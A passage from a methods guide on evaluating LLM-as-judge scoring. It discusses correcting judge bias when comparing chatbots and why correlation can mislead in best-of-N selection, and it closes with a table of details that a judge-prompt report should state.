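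The correction is still valuable when comparing chatbots, because a judge may be more generous to one of them. Arawjo found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is greatest when judges and people agree almost perfectly, plausibly because a very consistent judge makes even a small bias look significant. The correction requires human-rated replies from each chatbot, separate from those used to choose the prompt. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking of single replies, so it can't help a developer find the bad ones.

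### What a report should state

The reported correlation should match how the developer will use the judge. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on picking the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its correlation was 0.47 overall but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and 67% of pairs were tied. Choosing by its scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

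A report on a judge prompt should also state the following.

| Detail | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, including any examples | A "rewording" that asks a different question, or examples taken from the test replies |
| Number of prompts tried, and the replies used to choose | A winner that did well by chance |
| Model version and date of use | A change in the model that looks like a change in the chatbot |
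| Temperature, reasoning setting, token limit and answers per reply | A gain from averaging or reasoning that looks like a gain from wording |
| Number of unreadable answers and refusals, and their treatment | A correlation lowered by substitute scores, or distorted by dropping difficult replies |
| Lowest and highest correlation over several rewordings, and how often verdicts changed | A result that depends on one wording, or unstable verdicts behind a steady correlation |
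| Repeat agreement with the identical prompt | Random variation that looks like an effect of wording |
| Human ceiling, with the number of raters per reply | A low correlation that comes from disagreement between people |
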